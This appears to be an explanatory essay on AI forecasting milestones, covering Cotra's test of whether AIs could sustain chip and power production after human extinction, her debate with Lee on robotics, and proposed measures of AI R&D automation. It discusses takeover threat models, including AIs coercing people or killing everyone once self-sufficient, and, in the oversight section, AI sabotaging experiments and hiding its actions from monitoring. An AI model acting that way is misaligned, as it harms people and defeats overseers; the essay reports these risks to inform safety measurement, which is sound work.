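Most urgently, robots would have to repair and maintain the power supply and the buildings that house the chips, and eventually replace both. For a while, the AIs could run more copies of themselves on the same chips by making their code more efficient. Once those gains ran out, robots would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build data centres, power stations and more robots.

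To survive indefinitely, the AIs would also need substitutes for materials that run short, and ways to cope with heat and pollution from their own factories. They might need to protect themselves against geomagnetic storms, which are caused by solar activity and can damage power grids. Cotra expects all this to require science well beyond what people know today.

Reaching adequacy in AI production, meaning that machines alone produce something, is not enough. If they make a few chips a year and more than that break, the population shrinks. Suppose a share *w* of the chips fails each year, and the stock was growing by a share *g* a year before the people died. The factories were producing *g* + *w* of the stock each year, and the AIs must produce more than *w* by themselves. They can therefore grow only if the slowdown from losing the people is smaller than

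*g* / (*g* + *w*)

If a fifth of the chips fail each year and the stock had been doubling annually, chip production could fall by up to 83% and still replace the failed chips. If the stock had been growing by only 10% a year, production could fall by up to 33%. Robots and the machines in chip factories also wear out, so there are limits to how far their production could fall. Electricity should be easier, because the AIs would inherit power stations that used to supply people.

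Parity doesn't guarantee that AIs could survive without people. If losing the machines would cut production by 96% and losing the people would cut it by 95%, AI production has passed parity, but the AIs would still die out without the people.

### Why Cotra chose it

Cotra studies whether AI could take over the world. AIs that killed everyone before they could maintain themselves would soon shut down too, so they would have to become self-sufficient first to survive human extinction. Cotra warns against waiting for this milestone before putting safety measures in place, since AIs might take control while still depending on people for physical work, or persuade and coerce people into building what they need. Cotra still finds the milestone useful for thinking about present models, because an AI attempting a takeover would try to become less dependent on people, and others could watch for that.

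Cotra also wanted a milestone that brings out disagreements. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (Cotra, 2026), she suspects that many people who aren't worried about AI expect AGI very soon but expect it to take a very long time to change the physical world. They would give dates similar to hers for AGI, but later dates for when machines could run a quartz mine and a chip factory with nobody alive.

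### Capability and deployment

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, had earlier proposed a similar test as a definition of AGI. According to Coinlive, he asked whether AI could carry on civilisation by itself if all humans disappeared and the AI had robot bodies. This tests only the AI's ability, since it assumes the robot bodies. Cotra's version requires that the robots already exist or that the AIs can build them before the power fails.

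Cotra considers this dependence on deployment an advantage. She expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to automate as fast as they can, and doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the industry by more than a couple of years once AI has the necessary abilities. Anyone who expects a twenty-year delay has an important disagreement with her that a test of ability alone would not reveal.

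How much equipment an AI needs to be self-sufficient depends on how capable it is. Cotra's 2.5% chance of self-sufficient AI by the end of 2026 rested mainly on the possibility that AI at about the level of TED-AI would quickly work out how to keep its industry going with the roughly 10,000 humanoid robots then produced, or with other existing machines. She gave TED-AI itself a 5% chance, so she apparently thought that in about half of those cases the AI would become self-sufficient within months. That fraction seems high given that people still did nearly all the mining and construction.

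### From research to production

Cotra expects production to follow research quickly, mainly because she expects research supremacy to produce AI that learns new skills from orders of magnitude less data than today's systems need. Those skills would include controlling robots, electrical engineering and chipmaking. Reaching adequacy, parity and supremacy in production would then mostly require installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate.

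Production supremacy, the point at which human involvement only hinders production, is a much higher threshold than bare survival. Cotra thinks AI that could do every job in the chip and energy industries better without people would also win practically any physical competition with a measurable result, from mining ore to launching a rocket. By then, every country would depend on a fully automated military, and AI could very easily take over if it wanted to.

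Changing the domain while keeping the stage fixed moves her dates by only a little more than two years. Redwood Research gives her medians as early 2030 for research parity and mid 2032 for production parity. Her January forecast for self-sufficient AI is looser. She thought it possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. Ten years is five times the two years she gave for research adequacy, but self-sufficiency also requires a higher level of capability, and ten years is only an upper bound on her median.

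Cotra's forecast of a short gap between research and production depends on AI research speeding up a great deal. Interviewed in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a 10 to 20% chance that over the next three years AI improves itself many times over without much more computing power or new data. Kokotajlo gives this more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, four years after Cotra's ten-year window ends, though the two forecasts are not for quite the same event.

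### The debate with Timothy B. Lee

Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, expects self-sufficient AI much later. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a discussion with Cotra and Clara Collier for the magazine Asterisk, he gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, with a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. But he had also written that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years. On Lee's forecasts, going from thinking to physical self-sufficiency could therefore take forty years, compared with the few years Cotra adds for going from research to production.

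Lee bases this partly on having watched robots spread slowly. He once wrote that Starship's sidewalk delivery robots, which are little more than boxes on wheels, seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later the company had grown a lot, but its robots were still not everywhere. Lee isn't sure why, but suspects a mix of reliability, repairs and thin profit margins. Software was what slowed self-driving cars. Waymo's cars handled 99% of situations correctly ten years ago, but predicting when they would reach 99.99% turned out to be very hard.

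Cotra reads the self-driving case differently. If bad brains held the cars back, the solution was better AI, and she thinks the same is probably true of humanoid robots. Lee replies that the robots' bodies aren't good enough either. The human hand has many touch sensors and moves very precisely, while robots have trouble picking something up without crushing it. Collier adds the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers lack the sensors to record what a hand feels, so they can't collect the data to train a robot's sense of touch. However, self-driving cars make up for weaker eyes with radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers), and robots may similarly not need a human sense of touch.

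Dexterity isn't Lee's best argument, because he concedes that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks if people fitted the world's machines with bigger knobs. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) also notes that the company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers.

Repair is a harder problem. A human body can work for decades, while a prototype robot might need fixing after a few days. If each robot broke down once a week, a million robots would need 52 million repairs a year. With no people left, robots would have to do those repairs and make the spare parts. A robot population can sustain itself only if fixing a robot takes less robot labour than that robot supplies before it next breaks. Today's repair rates matter much less if people do the repairs, which is one reason robots could succeed commercially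 long before they become self-sufficient.

### How many robots, and by when

Lee expects that going from a working prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots would take 10 to 20 years. Cotra thinks an AI population of reasonable size would need millions of bodies. The table shows when total production since the start of 2026 would pass each level. HumanoidMegaHub, citing the market researcher Counterpoint, reports 38,000 humanoids for the first three quarters of 2026. The table uses 54,000 for the full year, which assumes the fourth quarter matches the third. The totals include robots that have worn out.

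| Humanoids needed | Output doubles every year | Output doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2030 | 2028 |
| 10 million | 2033 | 2030 |
| 100 million | 2036 | 2032 |
| 1 billion | 2040 | 2033 |

A thousandfold disagreement about how many robots are necessary shifts the date by ten years in the slower column and five in the faster one. The faster column follows the trend that Denain and Rivière found for 2022–2025, which they consider unreliable because it started from tiny numbers. That trend implies output of about 14 million robots in 2030, while they think 5 to 10 million a year is plausible by then, assuming a huge jump in demand at the end of 2027. New factories take time to build, and suppliers currently make enough precision reducers (the gears between a robot's motors and joints) for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. These estimates assume human engineers and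 workers, and leave out robots that help build robots, which matter a great deal in Cotra's scenario.

If the number of robots doubles every year, reaching 100 million takes ten years and reaching a billion takes fourteen. Both are within Lee's range of 10 to 20 years for scaling, so he and Cotra largely agree on how fast factories can expand but disagree about whether the expansion has begun. Cotra would extrapolate from today's humanoid robots, while Lee doesn't think those are the robots that need to be scaled up. Since his median is 50 years, he presumably expects a good enough prototype to take roughly 30 to 40 years.

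### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Lee asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained. The rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know details such as which setting keeps a particular machine from failing. AIs left without people could face the same problem.

Cotra answers that companies will already have trained AI on much of this knowledge, because automating chip production is profitable. She adds that AI may also be much better by then at learning unfamiliar jobs from textbooks and experiments, though it would do them badly at first. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss why this learning might not be fast. Their reason is that systems acting in the real world have to encounter real failures to learn from them, which takes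 time however capable the system is.

AIs that learn slowly might still survive, though. If a fifth of the chips fail each year and nobody makes new ones, about 11% are left after ten years and 1% after twenty. A much smaller population of AIs might then restart production, if the power stayed on. It is unclear whether a collapse followed by a recovery would meet Cotra's definition.

### Profit and the last one per cent

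Collier suggests that the financial case for automating chip factories is far stronger than for delivery robots. Lee is unsure, because although automation would save some salaries, most routine work in these factories is probably automated already, and the remaining people are there to fix machines. Cotra answers that the main benefit would be building more factories rather than saving on staff. AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can make, and expansion in the United States is short of trained workers. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable.

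This is a strong argument that companies will automate most of the work, but self-sufficiency requires automating all of it. Lee expects a specialised robot to do 95 to 99% of a job while a person carries parts to it or repairs it, because paying that person is cheaper than buying a humanoid. A company can stay very profitable this way forever. Collier points out that chipmaking also relies on thousands of products from other industries, where the incentive to automate is weaker.

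If AI production had 1,000 essential inputs and each independently had a 99% chance of running without people, the chance that all of them did would be about 0.004%. At 99.9% each, it would be 37%. Cotra replies that the inputs won't be independent. She expects general-purpose robots to learn many physical jobs at once, as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time. A robot that can do nearly any manual job would remove most of the remaining needs for people together. The disagreement about profit is therefore largely about whether such robots will be cheap enough to replace people in jobs such as carrying parts.

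Robots may not be the only route to self-sufficiency. Cotra can imagine superintelligent AI directing people and machines in laboratory research until it has small, self-replicating, partly biological machines that wouldn't need today's mines and chip factories. Lee accepts that smart enough AI would probably find some alternative, but thinks a new kind of technology could take decades to develop. He compares the problem to building an actual bird, which engineers still can't do although aeroplanes outperform birds in many ways. Neither has much evidence, and this route is the main reason a forecast based on counting robots could predict self-sufficiency far too late.

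### If some people remain

Cotra expects weaker versions of the milestone to be more useful for policy. In one, AI directs a group of unskilled people through cameras and earpieces. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, if people were willing to cooperate. Most of the gap between his forecast and Cotra's remains even under this weaker definition.

Cotra and Lee also disagree about how many people the AIs would need. Cotra suggests that a few thousand might be enough if millions of robots did the rest of the work. Lee thinks it would take far more, possibly tens of millions, because the jobs left for people are scattered. For example, someone has to be at a mine in Chile, and someone else has to crawl under a building to connect a cable. The number depends partly on what the AIs must keep running. Lee pictures a modern civilisation with all its products,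 but AIs would not need food or clothing, and could abandon most of the cable network and live in one region. Cotra's definition sets no minimum size, so a small AI population using simple chips would qualify if it could keep growing.

The number of people AIs depend on matters for safety because AIs that need a million people have to control a society, while coerced workers or a few willing helpers might be enough if they need only a thousand. Cotra guesses that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of people. She would like someone to map all of AI production, count how many people could die without affecting the AIs, and track that number over time.

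### What would change their minds

Cotra and Lee would both watch how many humanoids companies make and how well the robots work. Cotra especially wants measurements of robot hands, and says she would move her dates for the robot route later if general-purpose robotics stagnated for the next couple of years. Lee would move his earlier if cheap, easily repaired humanoids spread quickly, even mediocre ones. Cotra would count any robot that takes over a task in AI production, even a specialised one, but Lee would not be impressed by factory arms and driverless trucks that still need a helper, since he expects those anyway.

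Production has grown quickly, from about 16,000 humanoids made in all of 2025 to 38,000 shipped in nine months of 2026. These counts are rough. For the first half of 2026, *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) reports more than 22,000 shipments worldwide, while *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports more than 40,000 for China alone. Much of the recent growth came from theme parks, shops and public venues, so it shows little about whether the robots could maintain a power station.

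Evidence on ability supports Lee for now. The Information's *Robots Are in Their GPT-2 Era* describes AI-powered robots that struggle to untangle cables or chop vegetables. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, the most advanced robots are very likely to fail at anything outside their training data. It also reports that a Physical Intelligence model nearly managed to load a sweet potato into an air fryer without training on that task. Erdil expects robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed in 2027. Demonstration videos are weak evidence because a video may show the one success in a hundred attempts, as Newman (2026) warns in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*.

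Agility Robotics, a humanoid robot maker that listed its shares in November, may provide better data on cost and repairs. Black (2026), in *These Humanoid Robots Will Bring Clarity to All the Hype*, reports that the company's newest robots work longer between charges but that their high cost is still an obstacle. Investors will now get quarterly updates on demand and any mechanical problems. If breakdowns became much rarer over the next few years, Lee's main objection would be much weaker.

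## Measuring automation without a single threshold

Cotra and Lee would revise their dates based on several numbers, such as how many robots companies make and how often the robots break, rather than on a single event. Some researchers want to track the automation of AI R&D in the same way. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), led by a researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, is the most detailed plan for doing so. It proposes 14 measures and sets no level at which automation counts as complete. It recommends reading the measures together because any one of them can mislead.

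These seven bear most directly on whether a company still needs its researchers:

| Measure | What it records | Sign that people are becoming dispensable | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital share | Computing costs as a percentage of all R&D spending | It rises | Bigger training runs and dearer chips also raise it |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent on coding, experiments, meetings, prompting AI and checking its work | Hours shift from research to directing and checking AI | Software can't track someone thinking about a problem at home |
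| Headcount | Number and seniority of researchers in each team | It falls while progress continues | Companies may keep hiring until AI can do everything |
| Computing use | Amounts going to training, experiments, internal AI agents and customers | Internal agents take more, relative to customers | More efficient agents need less |
| High-stakes decisions | AI's part in decisions such as launching a large training run | People adopt AI's recommendations almost unchanged | Staff may play down AI's part to protect their reputations |
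| Permissions | What AI may do without human approval | AI may launch training runs and deploy models | Practice may differ from the official rules |
| Team comparisons | Results of people alone, AI alone and both together on the same tasks | AI alone does as well as the mixed team | Results depend on the tasks and on how skilled the people are |

Capital share is among the easiest measures to calculate, since companies already track their R&D spending, but it can fall even as AI gets better at the work. In the ten-stage project from the discussion of Cotra's test, the nine stages that AI does account for 47% of the cost. If AI becomes ten times as fast at them, its share drops to 8%, because nearly all the money goes to the person doing the tenth. The share reaches 100% only when AI takes over that last stage. Jones's model of research behaves the same way however strong the bottlenecks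 are, although spending on training runs could hide the drop at a real company.

A bigger problem is that most of these measures describe how a company works with its people, which may be a poor guide to how it would manage without them. If the time AI needs for the tenth stage falls from 189 weeks to just over one, the human-removal slowdown falls from 99% to almost nothing. But the person keeps doing that stage the whole time, so the capital share, headcount and timesheet don't change. Chan and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that AI could automate the last bottleneck and greatly speed up progress while the metrics barely changed.

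Team comparisons avoid this because they are small removal tests. If mixed teams complete ten projects in a month, AI alone four and people alone two, then removing the people cuts output by 60% and removing the AI cuts it by 80%. On those projects, AI has passed parity but is still far from Cotra's 25% limit. Recruiting skilled people for such experiments is expensive, but adding a run by AI alone costs little where researchers have already timed experts on a task. Mixed teams tend to do better on long, vague projects and AI alone on well-defined ones, so a company would need to test both kinds.

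### People as a safeguard

Laboratories may also keep people to catch mistakes and sabotage, and several of the other measures concern this role. A laboratory's researchers could add nothing to output and still be needed to check what the AI is doing. Cotra's test would miss this because it counts only lost progress. Chan and colleagues define an "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets.

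To estimate the gap, a company would sample AI-written code and analyses, note whether anyone had reviewed them, and record any defects found later. It would also tell an AI to sabotage experiments in a sealed-off copy of the company's systems, and count how often the company's safeguards caught the attempt. Finally, it would log real incidents, including how staff noticed them and whether the AI seemed to be pursuing a goal or had misunderstood its instructions.

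Raw incident counts can mislead because they don't account for how much agents are used. If agents run for 80% more hours and incidents rise by 50%, the rate per hour has fallen by a sixth. The recorded rate could also fall because AI has become better at hiding what it does.

Combining measures helps resolve some of these ambiguities. For example, when managers adopt an AI's recommendations unchanged, either the recommendations are good or the managers have stopped paying attention. If defects rose at the same time, that would point to inattention.

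### Who would collect the data

Companies would have to collect most of the data themselves, and they might understate automation for fear of regulation. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments receive the most sensitive figures, on computing use, capital share, high-stakes decisions and sabotage attempts, in confidence and perhaps as industry-wide totals. Nonprofits could estimate headcount and computing use from public sources, and could design the surveys and time-tracking software. Secrecy is an obstacle, since in 2024 many leading companies stopped disclosing how much computing power they use for pretraining.

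After their workshop, Toner and colleagues proposed a set of overlapping indicators. One group covers broad abilities that AI would need for research, such as handling messy tasks and learning new skills on the job. Another is a ladder of benchmarks whose four rungs are engineering, running experiments, having ideas, and setting strategy. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs, where a company is likely to need people longest. Their partial solution is to time how quickly AI climbs the lower rungs, which helps only if the upper rungs are not much harder.

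The remaining group of signs comes from inside companies, including how far the best internal model is ahead of the best public one. Another suggested measure is the fraction of improvements for which AI would deserve to be first author. This comes closer than counting lines of code to measuring whether people are dispensable, but somebody has to judge who deserves the credit.

Measures based on real work can also hide progress, because people move on to the work AI can't do yet. Steve Newman, a co-author of the workshop report, described this problem in 2023 in *Toward Better AI Milestones*. Suppose you track the percentage of open requests on public software projects that AI could handle. People will already have used AI for all the requests it can handle, so the percentage will always be close to zero. Counting the *closed* requests that AI resolved works better, but the result arrives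 late. Staff surveys can hide progress in the same way. If researchers move on to whatever AI can't do yet, they may report that it helps about as much as last year, even though it now does far more of the research.

Toner and colleagues set out options for disclosure that range from voluntary sharing to legal requirements. Governments could receive detailed figures and the public more general ones. Strict requirements could backfire if company lawyers then blocked the informal sharing that some participants with government experience valued. Toner and colleagues also list new protection for whistleblowers at AI companies as an option. Most existing protections cover reports of illegal conduct, and a secret leap in automation might break no law. OpenAI has since published figures on its agents' work and Anthropic has let METR inspect internal data, but both did so voluntarily.

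### One acronym, two milestones

People attach different meanings to "automated AI R&D", so shared measures would not help much. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about "ASARA" (AI Systems for AI R&D Automation). They took the acronym from Eth and Davidson, who use it for AI that can "substitute for any remote R&D workers" at leading AI companies, but in the interviews it meant AI that can "meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models".

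AI had arguably met the interview definition before the interviews began, since leading companies were already using it to speed up their research. If Anthropic is right that its latest model isn't close to replacing its research staff, AI still hasn't met Eth and Davidson's definition. The two milestones are therefore more than a year apart, and the gap is still growing.

Field and colleagues chose the broad wording to avoid steering participants towards one scenario. That is reasonable for interviews, but it makes the totals hard to interpret. Twenty of the 25 called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and they presumably meant more than help with coding. Participants also differed on how to recognise it. One would look for a tenfold uplift, while others would wait until companies no longer needed researchers. Another expected something like a gradual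 increase in the supply of labour, with no sharp boundary.

The study gives no overall forecast because its standard questions didn't ask for dates, but a few people volunteered them. A researcher at a leading AI company assumed that time horizons would double every four months and put 40-hour tasks perhaps five doublings away, which would be about spring 2027. By February 2026, METR's central estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was about 12 hours, more than three of those five doublings, though with a very wide margin of error. A PhD student expected AI to find much more efficient ways of pretraining models within one or two years, but doubted that current language models could produce a groundbreaking idea.

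### The case against milestones

Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI is a "normal technology" like electricity, object to the idea of a decisive capability threshold. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. Nobody could doubt that the bomb had exploded, and its use had immediate consequences. They expect AGI to be neither obvious nor immediately consequential.

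Their main reason is that a capability has economic effects only after people have built products around it, trained workers, reorganised companies and changed laws. They also distinguish an AI's capability from its power, which is what people allow it to do. No matter how capable an AI is, it can't do a medical researcher's whole job unless society lets it run large experiments on patients.

If AGI is defined by its effects on the world, nobody can apply the definition until adoption is complete. Test scores can be checked at once, but a definition based on them encourages companies to build AI that does well on the tests without being useful.

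Narayanan went further in a July 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, by treating self-improvement, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence as four separate kinds of progress, none of which implies another. Self-improvement alone could mean anything from an automated search for better training settings to AI that replaces the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas improve AI. Narayanan thinks AI capable of transforming the economy may already exist, because the remaining obstacles, such as regulation and unreliable products, lie mostly outside the laboratory. If so, the world has already passed an important capability threshold with little notice.

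The argument is strong for jobs and economic growth, but weaker for AI research. The companies that build AI also use it for research, so they can adopt it there in weeks instead of decades. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this. They doubt that self-improvement will lead to unlimited acceleration, but they admit they could be wrong and want systems that would give early warning of it.

In his discussion with Cotra, Narayanan asked advocates of government intervention for a continuous measure tied to the real world. Cotra suggested looking inside AI companies to see whether AI was leading teams, making purchasing decisions and moving large sums of money. Narayanan replied that such evidence would substantially change many of the views they had discussed. Narayanan, who criticizes milestones, and Cotra, who defines them, would therefore watch much the same data, but they expect different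 results. Cotra fears that companies will use AI almost entirely for further AI research, so that its effects reach everyone else late and suddenly, while Narayanan expects those effects to be gradual whatever happens inside the companies.

### Why rules still need a trigger

Somebody still has to decide when to act on a continuous measure. A legal duty to audit either applies or doesn't, and safety policies such as Anthropic's also tie particular steps to a threshold. The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed disagreed about "red lines", limits that should trigger a big response from companies or governments. One objected that the more concrete a red line is, the less it relates to the underlying danger. Several preferred mandatory reporting, but a reporting law also needs thresholds to settle which companies must report and which incidents count.

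Forecasters can partly avoid thresholds by predicting the level of a measure on a fixed date, such as the capital share of AI research in December 2028. Anyone planning around that forecast would still have to decide which level should worry them.

A rule can also depend on several measures at once. Suppose each of four measures has a 10% chance of raising a false alarm and a 30% chance of missing a real change, and that their errors are independent:

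| Trigger | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of missing a real change |
|---|---|---|
| One measure | 10% | 30% |
| Any one of the four | 34% | 1% |
| At least two of the four | 5% | 8% |

Requiring two signals is better in both respects than relying on one, but their errors probably aren't independent. In the ten-stage project, three measures stay flat together while people become dispensable, and adding more measures of the same kind wouldn't help.

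A vague threshold can be useful for planning while it is still far away. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers far below can sensibly decide to rope themselves together before they enter the cloud, but once they are in a thin mist, they can't agree on whether they have reached it. Ord writes that concepts like AGI are "markedly less useful when you get close to them", and thinks AI is already in the mist.

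Ord instead forecasts AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. The median is 2038, and the 80% range is 3 to 100 years. This definition has a similar problem because it combines two events that could happen years apart, and the date depends on the later one.

### If the thresholds converge

Someone who expects very fast progress could object that the choice of threshold hardly matters. If AI goes from matching human ability to far exceeding it within months, every later milestone arrives at nearly the same time.

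How close together they fall depends on how quickly progress accelerates. Suppose the first doubling of some ability takes *d* months and each later one takes a fraction *k* of the time of the one before. However many doublings follow, the total time is less than

*d* / (1 − *k*)

The table applies this to the ten-stage project, where each halving of the time AI needs for the last stage counts as a doubling of ability, and the first halving after parity takes six months:

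| Time for each later halving | Parity to a 25% slowdown | 25% to no slowdown | Limit for all later thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still six months | 15 months | 4 months | None |
| 10% shorter each time | 14 months | 3 months | 5 years after parity |
| Half as long each time | 10 months | Under 1 month | 1 year after parity |

Mild acceleration barely changes the gaps. The objection holds only in something like the last row, where each improvement brings the next one far sooner and neither diminishing returns nor a shortage of computing power slows progress. A single doubling of the pace, such as METR estimated at Anthropic, would halve the gaps but wouldn't keep shrinking them.

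Of the scenarios that Toner and colleagues describe, only compounding growth clearly gives this result. If capabilities level off, AI may never reach the later thresholds. If people keep finding new kinds of work that AI can't do, progress could become very fast while the human-removal slowdown stayed high. Milestones based on speed would then move further from those based on replacing people.

Convergence across different fields also requires that skill at AI research quickly become skill at everything else. Participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe disagreed about whether it would. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord argued that even an extraordinarily intelligent system produced by self-improvement might lack the abilities to transform the economy immediately. Milestones within AI research could therefore fall within weeks of one another while self-sufficient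 AI remained years away.

When AI reaches different thresholds at nearly the same time, the choice of threshold matters less for forecasts but more for safety rules. In the fastest case above, AI goes from parity to no slowdown in about 11 months. A government would receive three or four quarterly reports in that time, each covering a quarter that had already ended. A rule meant to give people time to respond would need a trigger well before parity.
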